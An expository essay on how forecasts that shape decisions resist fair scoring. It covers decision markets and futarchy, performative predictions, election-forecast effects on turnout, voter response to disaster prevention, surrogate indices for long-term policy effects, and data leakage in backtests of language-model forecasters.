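The Brier score rewards honest forecasts when the question will be settled whatever the forecaster says. An adviser's forecasts, however, also determine which option is tried, and therefore which forecast can be scored. Suppose an adviser believes that option A has a 20% chance of success and option B has a 55% chance, and that her client will pick whichever option she rates higher.

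| What she reports | Client picks | True chance of success | Her expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20%, B 55% | B | 55% | 0.2475 |
| A 20%, B 10% | A | 20% | 0.16 |

Lying about B improves her score. The client never tries B, so no one can score her false 10% estimate. A will probably fail, but she gave it only a 20% chance of success, so her record will look good.

An adviser who is scored on her forecasts can improve her score by steering the client to the option with the most predictable result, even if that result is failure. This works because the expected penalty for an honest forecast is q(1 − q), where q is the probability she gives, and this is largest at 50% and shrinks as q approaches 0 or 100%. An adviser can also do this unintentionally. If clients hire people with good scores, someone who sincerely underrates uncertain options will get better scores and more work.

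The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm gave the first formal account of the problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They showed that a client with a single adviser can get her to reveal the best option. One way is to pay her a bonus of 1 if the chosen option succeeds and subtract her Brier penalty whether or not it does. If the option's chance of success is q and she reports it honestly, her expected pay is q − q(1 − q), or q². This is 0.30 if she recommends B and 0.04 if she steers the client to A. She also has no reason to misstate B's chance, though she can say anything about A as long as she rates it lower. The disadvantage is that her pay now depends on the client's success as well as on her accuracy.

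This solution fails when many people contribute forecasts in turn, as they do in a *decision market*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. The organiser opens one prediction market for each option, and traders bet on the outcome if the client chooses that option. The client compares the prices and decides. The organiser then cancels the bets on the rejected option and returns the money because the condition on those bets can never be met, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains.

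In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%. Traders earn the amount by which they improve on the previous forecast, so a trader who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting A's price. But if she is honest about both developers, the manager hires B and cancels the bets on A. So she raises A's price to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A, and she collects her profit. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that her misleading bets on B cost her nothing, because they are cancelled when A is hired.

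Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can prevent dishonest forecasts if the client always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the proof, showing that traders have a reason to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen, including the ones that look worst. The scoring must also correct for each option's chance of being chosen, by dividing its score by that probability.

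In the single-adviser example, suppose the client picks the higher-rated option 95% of the time and the other 5%. Without the correction, lying still gives the adviser a better expected score, 0.17 compared with 0.24 for honesty. With the correction, the probabilities cancel out, and her expected score is the sum of what she would get if the client tried both options. Honesty gives 0.2475 + 0.16, or about 0.41. Giving B a 10% chance raises this to 0.61, because her error about B now counts in full.

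The client's chance of success falls only from 55% to 53.25%, but the payments become much less predictable. If the client picks the option that had a 5% chance of being chosen, the adviser's score is multiplied by 20. If that chance were 1%, the score would be multiplied by 100. Chen and colleagues prove that the organiser's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance of picking an option approaches zero.

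The drawback is more serious in politics. A government using this method to decide whether to go to war would have to be willing to start a war its advisers thought was a mistake if a random draw selected that option. Chen and colleagues doubt that even a manager would knowingly risk hiring the slower developer, and call this "simply not credible behavior". A government that has seen the forecasts has a strong reason to ignore the draw. If the advisers expect this, they again have a reason to mislead the government.

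*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring experts on their forecasts of a proxy, something related to the options' consequences that people can observe whatever the client decides. The client can then simply choose the best option. But the method works only as well as the proxy does, and a good proxy for the effects of a war or a constitution is hard to find. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still described using decision markets for real decisions as generally a hard problem.

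### When better outcomes don't mean a better policy

Even an honest and accurate conditional forecast can mislead a client, because outcomes may be better where governments adopt a policy even if the policy doesn't improve them. The pseudonymous writer Dynomight gives a medical example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

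Hanson planned to use conditional prices as advice. His slides on *Conditional Markets* compare the chance of war if a government moves its troops with the chance if it does not. Open Philanthropy (2014) recorded other uses he had in mind, such as choosing between aid projects and deciding whether a company should keep its chief executive. He calls government by such markets *futarchy*. Dynomight objects that the prices measure the probability of an outcome given that somebody takes an action, while a decision-maker needs to know what the action would cause.

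One of Dynomight's examples is a no-fly zone over Ukraine. If President Trump declared one, traders would worry about clashes between American and Russian forces. They would also conclude that he was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that traders think a president is equally likely to be reckless or cautious. The risk of nuclear war is 6% under a reckless president and 1% under a cautious one, and a no-fly zone adds one percentage point to either. A reckless president has an 80% chance of declaring the zone, and a cautious one has a 20% chance.

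The risk of war given a no-fly zone is then 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 2%, or 6%. The risk without one is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and would score well over enough cases. But the zone itself causes only one of the four percentage points of difference between them. A good track record on conditional forecasts is therefore not enough to show that an adviser understands what policies do.

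The blogger Anders_H had made the general objection earlier, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* in 2015, and Hanson had discussed a version of it since 1999. Dynomight added a proof that no change to the payouts can solve the problem as long as the organiser cancels bets when the price is too low. Two traders can agree about everything that would happen if the market went ahead but disagree about what would happen otherwise. They will pay the same price, so no one can tell from the price which trader is right about the policy.

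Dynomight also tried to show that the problem remains when the market itself makes the decision. In its example, a market will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price, and contracts pay $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B. If they later learn that B always lands heads, its price will rise and they will win. If they learn that it always lands tails, the organiser will flip A and refund them.

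Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Until then, traders priced B well above A, although they all knew B was less likely to land heads. The prices were correct by the time the market closed.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson accepts that prices can be badly wrong in such cases, but says this happens because new information arrives after traders set a price, and somebody then uses it to make the decision. He calls the result *decision selection bias* and thinks organisers can usually avoid it. They can allow trading by people with inside knowledge of the decision, and announce its timing just before it happens, so that no information arrives between the last price and the choice. If nobody knows when the decision will come, they can run a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

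The bias can be large without these precautions. In another of Dynomight's cases, the market might close on any day and is equally likely to close before or after coin B is revealed. A contract on B should then cost 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for A. Even if B had only a 45% chance of being the always-heads coin, its contract would cost 62 cents. If the market closed before the revelation, B would be chosen even though A had a 60% chance of heads.

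Hanson's precautions work better for some decisions than for others. A central bank announces its interest rates on a fixed timetable and publishes much of its reasoning, so traders may know nearly everything that will influence the choice. A president considering a no-fly zone has secret intelligence and private motives. Letting officials trade on that knowledge would help the price reflect it, but would also let them profit from their own decisions.

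A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias would survive even if the market had full control. Its example is a proposed giant bronze bull in Times Square, built as a monument to prosperity. Suppose national welfare is 100 in good times and 90 in bad, the two are equally likely, and building the bull would lower welfare by 1. Suppose also that traders believe the market approves such projects in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times. They will then expect welfare of 97 if the market approves the bull and 92 if it doesn't, so the market approves it even though everyone knows it is a waste.

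This argument depends on the 80% figure. If the price alone determines approval and every trader can see it, approval should tell traders nothing new. The essay answers that private information is scattered among traders, who may come to share a self-fulfilling superstition about what approval means. That is possible, but there is little evidence for it. The main real example is a set of markets at Ford in the mid-2000s, in which employees bet on how customers would react to new car features if Ford tested them. Features with low market prices did even worse than those prices implied, perhaps because traders assumed that managers would only test promising ideas. But managers, rather than the price alone, decided what to test, so this looks more like the bias that Hanson already accepts.

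The essay's criticism of random choice is stronger. Suppose bets count only in the 1% of cases that a coin flip decides, and officials follow the prices about 80% of the time in the rest. A company that wants a government contract could push up the price of its own bid. Officials would then give it the contract about 79% of the time, and it would risk losing its bets only 0.5% of the time. By the essay's formula, the company could put about 158 times the value of the contract at risk and still come out ahead. A trader who knew that a rival company was better would have to tie up a similar amount for a 0.5% chance of profit.

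Dynomight would like to see more conditional markets. A client can treat their prices like any other observed correlation and ask what else would be different in a world where the government chose a given policy.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the outcome once enough people hear it. If voters read that a candidate has a 90% chance of winning, some of her supporters may not bother to vote, which could make the forecast slightly wrong.

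Win probabilities sound much more decisive than the polls behind them. Gelman notes that a poll share of 52%, with a margin of error of four points, corresponds to an 84% chance of winning the popular vote. Journalists used to call such a poll a statistical dead heat.

In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested how people react to forecasts of a candidate's vote share and of her chance of winning. In Study 1, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel read about an invented Senate race in which one candidate shared most of their views. Each was randomly shown a forecast of her vote share, her chance of winning, or both. The vote shares ran from 45% to 55%, and the matching chances from 13% to 87%. The table shows the average answers when she was furthest ahead.

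| What respondents saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| She will get 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| She has an 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

The same lead looked like a landslide to respondents when they saw it as a probability of winning. Some had confused that probability with the share of the vote. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost the same number as the candidate's expected vote share.

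In Study 2, 1,171 participants played a five-round game. Each started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Each member gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, participants saw an expected vote share and a win probability, both of which the researchers had chosen at random.

Participants voted less as the win probability moved away from 50%, whichever team was ahead. At 70% the share who voted was 3.4 percentage points lower than at 50%, and at 90% it was 6.9 points lower. Differences in the vote share had no detectable effect. In a follow-up with groups of about 32 to 512, telling participants how many people were playing also had no detectable effect. Participants don't seem to have calculated the odds of casting the deciding vote, and probably relied on a rough sense of whether either team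 could still win.

Forecasts in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of beating Donald Trump, but she lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than one percentage point each. Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have affected the result, partly because the websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences.

Nate Silver said the paper should not have been published, arguing that it showed people were underconfident when they saw probabilities. Gelman reviewed the argument in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) and saw no evidence of underconfidence. But the table gives Silver some support, since people who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning put her chance at 70% on average. It also supports Westwood and colleagues, since the same people expected her to win by nearly 30 points.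 Whether people stay at home depends on which of these beliefs guides them, and Study 1 can't show that. About 93% of its respondents said they would vote, whatever forecast they saw.

The psychologist Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, also found that probabilities led people to overestimate the margin. But he found no significant effect on whether they intended to vote, even after combining four studies with 854 people. He added that forecasts distort people's beliefs most when one side is far ahead, which is also when a great many people would have to stay home to change the result. Westwood's team replied that people can say they will vote without giving anything up, which is why their game charged people to vote. Gelman thought Urminsky's data were too noisy to rule out an effect large enough to matter, and concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could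 swing an election.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after mainland exit polls were released. But exit polls leave much less doubt about the result than forecasts do. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports a field experiment on how close voters thought the 2010 races for governor were. According to Westwood and colleagues, postcards about closeness had no effect on turnout, though nobody could check whether people had read them. Telephone messages did have an effect in another study.

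Gelman supposed that people who follow forecasts became 5% less likely to vote, and that two-thirds of them were Democrats. If they made up a fifth of the electorate, Clinton would have lost about a third of a point from her margin. That is more than the 0.2 points by which she lost Michigan, but less than the 0.7 and 0.8 points by which she lost Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Natalie Jackson, whose model gave Clinton a 98% chance of winning, wrote for the Center for Politics in 2020 that she doubted anyone would find large shifts in votes, but noted that about 80,000 votes had decided the 2016 election.

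An effect of this size would barely change a forecaster's score. In Gelman and colleagues' example for the 2020 election, it would lower an 87.5% chance of winning to about 86%. It would take thousands of years of election results to detect such a small difference.

Forecasts can also influence officials. James Comey, then director of the FBI, later said he had been certain Clinton would win when he told Congress shortly before the 2016 election that he was reopening an investigation into her emails. Forecasts affect other forecasters too. On election night in 2018, an error in FiveThirtyEight's live model briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House, and the price on the PredictIt market rose above 50%. So when a market and a model agree, their forecasts may not be independent.

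### The warning that prevents the event

A forecast can influence the outcome much more when it goes to someone with the power to act on it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if making it influences the predicted outcome, and *stable* if it is still the best prediction after it has had that influence.

Suppose an analyst warns a government about riots in towns that each have an 80% chance of a riot if nobody intervenes. For every ten percentage points of risk she announces, the government sends enough mediators to reduce the true risk by seven points. If she announces 80%, the risk falls to 24%. About three times out of four there is no riot, and she looks like an alarmist. Her expected Brier score is about 0.50, twice as bad as if she had always answered 50%.

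She could protect her record by announcing 47%. The government would then send fewer mediators, and riots would happen in 47% of towns. Her forecast would be stable and perfectly calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.25, close to the best she could get, but it would lead to nearly twice as many riots as the warning that made her look foolish.

Other forecasts make themselves true. Suppose a coalition's partners stay when they hear that it has a 10% chance of collapsing, but prepare to leave when they hear 90%. Two advisers could give these opposite forecasts, and either may prove accurate if people believe it, so an adviser could score well without understanding the coalition.

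The riot analyst can avoid some of the trouble by making her forecasts conditional. She can say that the risk of a riot is 80% if the government does nothing and 24% if it sends mediators in full strength. But if governments always send the mediators, we can fairly score only the 24% forecast. If riots then break out in 24% of the towns, the result fits her forecasts, but it fits equally well a critic's view that the risk would have been 24% even without the mediators.

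## Judging a policy before its full results arrive

Elected governments usually face voters every four or five years, but many policies take longer than that to show results. A flood barrier may stand for decades before a serious flood tests it, and a better primary school will not affect its pupils' earnings until they are adults. Voters and officials therefore have to judge many policies on early results or none at all.

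Suppose an adviser persuades a mayor to build a flood barrier in a town with a 5% chance of a serious flood each year. The barrier takes two years to build, and the next election is two years after that. The chance of a flood between the barrier's completion and the election is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. Over fifty years it is about 92%. The town will almost certainly need the barrier one day, but there is about a 90% chance that by the election it will have cost money without yet stopping a flood. If a flood does come and the barrier holds, people may not realise what damage it prevented, as with the riots that the mediators prevented.

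### Whether voters reward prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward this kind of spending. They matched federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which was mostly payments to victims, from preparedness, such as flood control and emergency training. After allowing for national swings, they checked whether the president's party did better in a county when the county had received more money than usual.

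Increasing relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per resident gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, and even the top of the 95% range implies a gain of only about 0.1 points for the same increase.

Yet spending on preparedness seems to have been worthwhile. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in total, after discounting future savings. The margin of error in their damage estimate alone means the total could be anywhere from roughly $3 to $27. The next dollar might also save less than the average one if governments fund the most urgent projects first. By their formula, only about a third of the savings arrive in the first election cycle that benefits, so most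 come under later governments. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent almost 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

Two of Healy and Malhotra's tests gave little support to the idea that voters ignore preparedness spending because they are impatient. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when they started and finished within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main reason. Money spent in the last year before an election also had about the same effect as money spent over three years. Neither test rules out impatience for results, because even a project completed within one term may not face a disaster for years. Voters also responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, not to collective relief such as clearing debris, so they may be rewarding what they personally receive.

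Later researchers have mostly challenged the idea that voters don't want prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 Americans and found that 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the opposite. Respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief, even though respondents read that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it.

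People may support disaster preparation in a survey but vote differently, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. They found 11 general-election referendums proposed by state legislatures that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all general-election referendums proposed by state legislatures. With only 11 cases, that difference amounts to less than one referendum, but the 82% approval rate is hard to reconcile with widespread opposition to prevention.

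Both studies could be right. The survey told people what each governor had spent, while real voters may never hear about a new drainage channel or may doubt that it will work. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked people in a part of Malawi that floods almost every year to choose between imaginary parliamentary candidates. Respondents preferred candidates who had worked on relief to those who had worked on preparedness. But when they learned how well the work had turned out, they valued effective preparedness about as much as effective relief.

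Such doubts can be reasonable. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that fully rational voters may punish a politician for spending more on prevention, even when they know that governments spend too little on it. The voters in the model can't see the politician's motives. Hartmann explains that they also know less than the politician about whether the work is needed, and that a corrupt politician could profit from it either way.

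In recent elections, voters have not consistently rewarded climate policies. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, found that a programme helping households in Mexico City cope with water shortages won votes for the party that ran it. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found that California's temporary ban on insurers dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfires had no overall effect on support for incumbents. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) examined American counties that received private investment because of the Inflation Reduction Act, a large climate law of 2022. It found no consistent reward or punishment in the 2024 elections, although the law promised benefits soon and had few direct costs. A policy may therefore fail to win votes for reasons other than slow results, and an election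 result is poor evidence of whether a policy worked.

### Advice that pays off under the next government

If future clients judge the adviser who recommended the flood barrier by whether her past clients won re-election, she has a reason to recommend projects that show results before the next election. A rival who told another mayor to resurface the roads will probably look better, because drivers notice new roads within weeks. Even a flood may not show whether the barrier was good advice, since a later mayor may have neglected or changed it.

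A later government may also end a programme before its value is clear. In the late 1990s, the American disaster agency FEMA ran a scheme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million. Healy and Malhotra report that the Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the scheme supposedly helped to limit. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who had launched the scheme, gained about 1.9 points more in participating counties than elsewhere. Those counties may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that voters might reward prevention if they can see it happening.

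Public support can fade before the work is finished. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The two surveys' questions differed slightly, but that can hardly explain so large a drop.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short said that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention. This political advice rests mainly on surveys in which people knew about the spending, so an official who follows it should probably make sure that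 voters hear about the project before the election.

### What the first results of a housing experiment missed

Researchers can choose at random who receives a policy, which lets them test it much better than voters can. The people who don't receive it show what would have happened without it, which solves the problem of seeing only one course of history. But even a good experiment can mislead if people judge it too early.

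From 1994 to 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran an experiment called Moving to Opportunity in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. It enrolled 4,604 low-income families with children, all living in public or subsidised housing in very poor neighbourhoods, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received help finding a home and a voucher towards private rent, which for the first year they could use only in areas where fewer than 10% of people were poor. A second group received an ordinary housing voucher, and a third received no voucher.

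The early evaluations found that moving greatly improved adults' mental and physical health, and that families were safer. But repeated studies found no significant effect on the earnings or employment of adults and older teenagers. Neighbourhoods therefore seemed to have little influence on how well people did economically.

Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) returned to the experiment in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, when more of the younger children had grown up. They linked the families to tax records up to 2012 and separated the children who were under 13 at the start from those who were 13 to 18. Only about half of the families offered the restricted voucher used it, so the table shows both the effect of being offered it and the larger estimated effect of moving with it.

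| Age at the start | Effect of the offer on yearly income | Effect of moving with the voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | +$1,624 | +$3,477 (31%) |
| 13 to 18 | −$967 | |
| Adults | | −$734 (−5%) |

The gain for younger children was statistically significant, and they were more likely to go to college. Chetty and colleagues found no clear effect on the income of older children or adults. The researchers suggest that moving to a very different place disrupts a child's life, and that only children who move young spend enough years in the new place to make up for the disruption.

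The early evaluators were right about the adults, whose earnings had still not improved many years later, but it was a mistake to apply that finding to everybody. The oldest children reached working age first, so the first evidence on children's earnings came from those who had gained least from moving. Chetty and colleagues confirm that they too would have found no effect if they had used data only up to 2008 and had not split the children by age. A child who was eight in 1996 turned 24 in 2012, four presidential elections later.

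Anyone who splits an experiment into enough groups will eventually find one with an impressive result, so the age split deserves some suspicion. But Chetty and colleagues had a good reason to choose it beforehand, because a separate study of more than five million families had suggested that children gained more if they moved younger. They also ran a test that allowed for the many ways of dividing the sample, and found that chance alone would produce results like the younger children's less than 1% of the time. Children who took up the ordinary voucher gained about half as much as those who moved with the restricted one, and their drop in neighbourhood poverty was also about half as large.

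Later evidence also supports the finding. The families in Moving to Opportunity had volunteered, so they may have been unusually ready to benefit. In *Moved to Opportunity*, Chyn (2018) studied families who had to leave public housing because the authorities were demolishing it, and found that their children benefited too.

The newer verdict still depends partly on a forecast. Chetty and colleagues estimate that moving at about age eight raises a child's lifetime earnings by $302,000, but they had observed the children's earnings only in early adulthood. The estimate will be wrong if the earnings gap changes by the time the children are fifty.

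### Predicting the late outcome from the early ones

A government that can't wait twenty years for full results could judge a policy by an early measurement, called a *surrogate*, that stands in for the later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposed combining several surrogates into one prediction of the long-term effect.

Suppose a government tests a new employment programme in a randomised experiment and wants to know how the programme will affect earnings ten years later. The method has three steps.

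1. Find older records of people whose early results and later earnings are both known, and use them to learn how one predicts the other. Suppose these records show that people who had a job in the first year earned $4,000 a year more, ten years later, than similar people who did not.
2. Measure the same early results in the new experiment. Suppose 50% of the people offered the programme have a job in the first year, compared with 40% of the control group.
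3. Use the older records to predict each person's later earnings, and compare the two groups' averages. The programme raised employment by 10 percentage points, so the predicted gain is 0.10 × $4,000, or $400 a year per person.

In general, let S stand for a person's early results and X for her background, such as age and education. The surrogate index, μ(S, X), is the average later outcome in the older records among people with the same S and X. The estimated effect is then

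average μ(S, X) in the programme group − average μ(S, X) in the control group

This equals the true long-term effect only under three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out. The first is that the two groups in the new experiment were similar at the start, as they should be after random assignment. The second, *surrogacy*, is that once we know a person's early results and background, knowing whether she was in the programme doesn't help us predict her later earnings. The third, *comparability*, is that early results predict later ones in the same way in the older records and the new experiment.

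Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California, which had been tested in an experiment at several sites and whose long-term results were already known. They used employment in the first six quarters to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. *The Surrogate Index*, Opportunity Insights' summary of the work, says the method could have given the answer within a year and a half, with a standard error 35% smaller than researchers would have got by waiting.

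A prediction can be more precise than a measurement of the real outcome because illness, divorce and luck affect people's employment over nine years independently of the programme, and the index leaves out much of that noise. Cutting the standard error by 35% improves precision as much as making the experiment about 2.4 times larger. But the standard error reflects only sampling error, not the chance that one of the assumptions is false.

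The California test was also fairly easy, because the early and late measures were both employment and the first six quarters made up a sixth of the nine years being predicted. Predicting a child's adult income from her school marks, or a country's stability from its first election, would be harder.

### How the prediction can miss

In the employment example, the index predicts a gain of $400 a year whatever happens to people after the first year, so the true effect could be quite different.

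| What happens | Gain from the extra jobs | Other effects | True effect | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The jobs are worth what older records suggest | $400 | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| The programme also teaches skills | $400 | $300 | $700 | $400 |
| The jobs lead nowhere | $100 | $0 | $100 | $400 |
| The jobs replace college | $400 | −$600 | −$200 | $400 |

In the second row, participants learn a skill that can raise their later pay whether or not they have a job in the first year, which breaks the surrogacy assumption. If 60% of them eventually use the skill and earn $500 more as a result, the average gain is $300. The index misses all of it because it counts only first-year jobs. The same thing would have happened in Moving to Opportunity if researchers had used the parents' earnings as a surrogate for their children's. The parents' earnings didn't rise, so the index would have predicted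 no benefit for children who gained thousands of dollars a year.

In the third row, each extra job adds only $1,000 to later yearly earnings instead of $4,000. This could happen if the programme places people in temporary work with no prospects, unlike the jobs in the older records. It could also happen if the $4,000 estimate was too high, because people who found work on their own may have been healthier or more determined than those who didn't, and would have earned more later anyway. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden differences of this kind lead to overestimates of long-term effects.

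The last row is the most dangerous for a client. Suppose the programme pushes people into the first available job, and 5% of participants give up a college course that would have raised their yearly earnings by $12,000. Averaged over all participants, that loss is $600 a year, which outweighs the $400 gain from the jobs. Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a policy improves the early measure but worsens the final outcome.

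A larger experiment would make people more confident in the $400 but would not fix any of these problems. Measuring more early results can help, because a test of participants' skills might reveal the missing $300 and a record of college enrolment might reveal the missing $600. Evaluators can also check the index's predictions as results come in. If it predicts a gain of $300 in the third year and the actual gain is $600, they have good reason to doubt its forecast for the tenth year.

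### Checks against results that did arrive

Online companies have tested early measurements far more often than governments have, because they run thousands of randomised experiments a year. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes one company's experiment in which a surrogate index's estimates after the first month were statistically indistinguishable from the actual effect on revenue over 18 months.

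*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad, or the reverse, between the short and long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself. In 200 experiments at Netflix, 95% of the time the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

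That figure should be compared with a base rate. If Netflix rejected 90% of the changes it tested, someone who always said no would also be right about 90% of the time. Two months is also short compared with the decades that matter for housing or education. Even when early and later results support the same decision about whether to launch a change, the early estimate of its effect may be too large or too small. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements could more than double between two months and a year.

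In some kinds of experiment, the early effect later reverses. For a random group of users, Facebook ranked posts without some of its quality checks, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Similarly, a politician's tax cut or building boom could please people at first and cause trouble later.

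The experts were most doubtful about surrogates based only on past records, as in the employment example. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, several such methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. Two organisations reported that these surrogates usually led to the same decisions as the long-term results. But companies run few long experiments, so they may not notice when a surrogate fails. Most of the experts preferred to learn from past experiments in which both the early and late effects were known, though few platforms have enough of them. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

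Opportunity Insights hopes to use old experiments to build a public library of surrogate indices for social policy. This could work for job training, where a single experiment can follow thousands of people and governments keep running similar programmes. It would be much harder for Marta's electoral reform, because each country would count as one case and she found only 30 elections held under similar rules. Even if somebody had followed all those countries for twenty years, there would be too few to show which early signs predict a democracy's later health.

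## Tests that do not wait for the outcome

Some of Marta's questions about the electoral reform won't resolve until 2032, but her client may want evidence this month about whether her forecasts are good. Researchers have four ways to get it. They can ask forecasters about the past, ask them about a simulated world, check whether a forecaster's predictions contradict one another, or compare those predictions with other people's. Much of this work concerns AI systems, which can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon.

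### Predicting the past

In a *backtest*, a forecaster predicts past events, supposedly using only what people knew beforehand. Human experts can rarely do this, because they already know what happened. A language model seems better suited, since it learned from text collected up to a certain date, its *cutoff*. Researchers can ask a model with a 2023 cutoff about the 2024 elections and score its answers the same day.

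*Leakage* happens when a forecaster who should not know the outcome gets information about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found signs of leakage in several published tests.

A language model tested on past events may have learned some of the outcomes from its training data. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of its GPT-4o model. Researchers asked the model when President Biden had met President Xi of China in 2023, and it answered that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, although the meeting was announced only on 8 November. They admit this could have been a lucky guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. It is safer to ask only about events after a model's release.

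*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a test for memorised outcomes in financial backtests. The researchers give the model a company's name and a date, but no news, and ask what it recalls. A model trained on text about that day will tend to give a definite answer, while one that wasn't should decline. The same test could work with a country and the date of a vote.

Search results can also leak the answer. Many forecasting systems search the web, and in a backtest the researchers limit them to pages from before the chosen date. Paleka and his co-authors searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and allowed only pages from January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize. Removing such pages doesn't solve the problem, because the way a modern search engine ranks old pages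 can reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

Leakage through the choice of questions is harder to notice. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest in 2025 could include the question because her death in 2022 settled it. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health. Similarly, the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" could have resolved by January 2024 only if a war had started. At least 3.8% of the questions in a set compiled by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and in another set, PROPHET, a forecaster could infer the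 answers to at least 10% from the timing.

Even 10% of questions leaking is enough to distort a comparison. If a model's Brier score is 0.20 on genuine questions and close to zero on the leaked ones, its average improves to 0.18. Detecting a real difference in skill of that size would take 441 independent questions. If every model benefits equally, the leak doesn't change their ranking, but it still biases any comparison with people who made their forecasts at the time.

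A related problem is that questions written afterwards from news reports can reveal their own answers. One such question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues judged that more than 90% of the questions in that set were too specific to have been asked in advance, though they call this estimate subjective. They then trained a small language model from 2021 on part of the set, without giving it any news about the events. It answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, whereas always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The model had probably learned the question writers' habits rather than how the world works.

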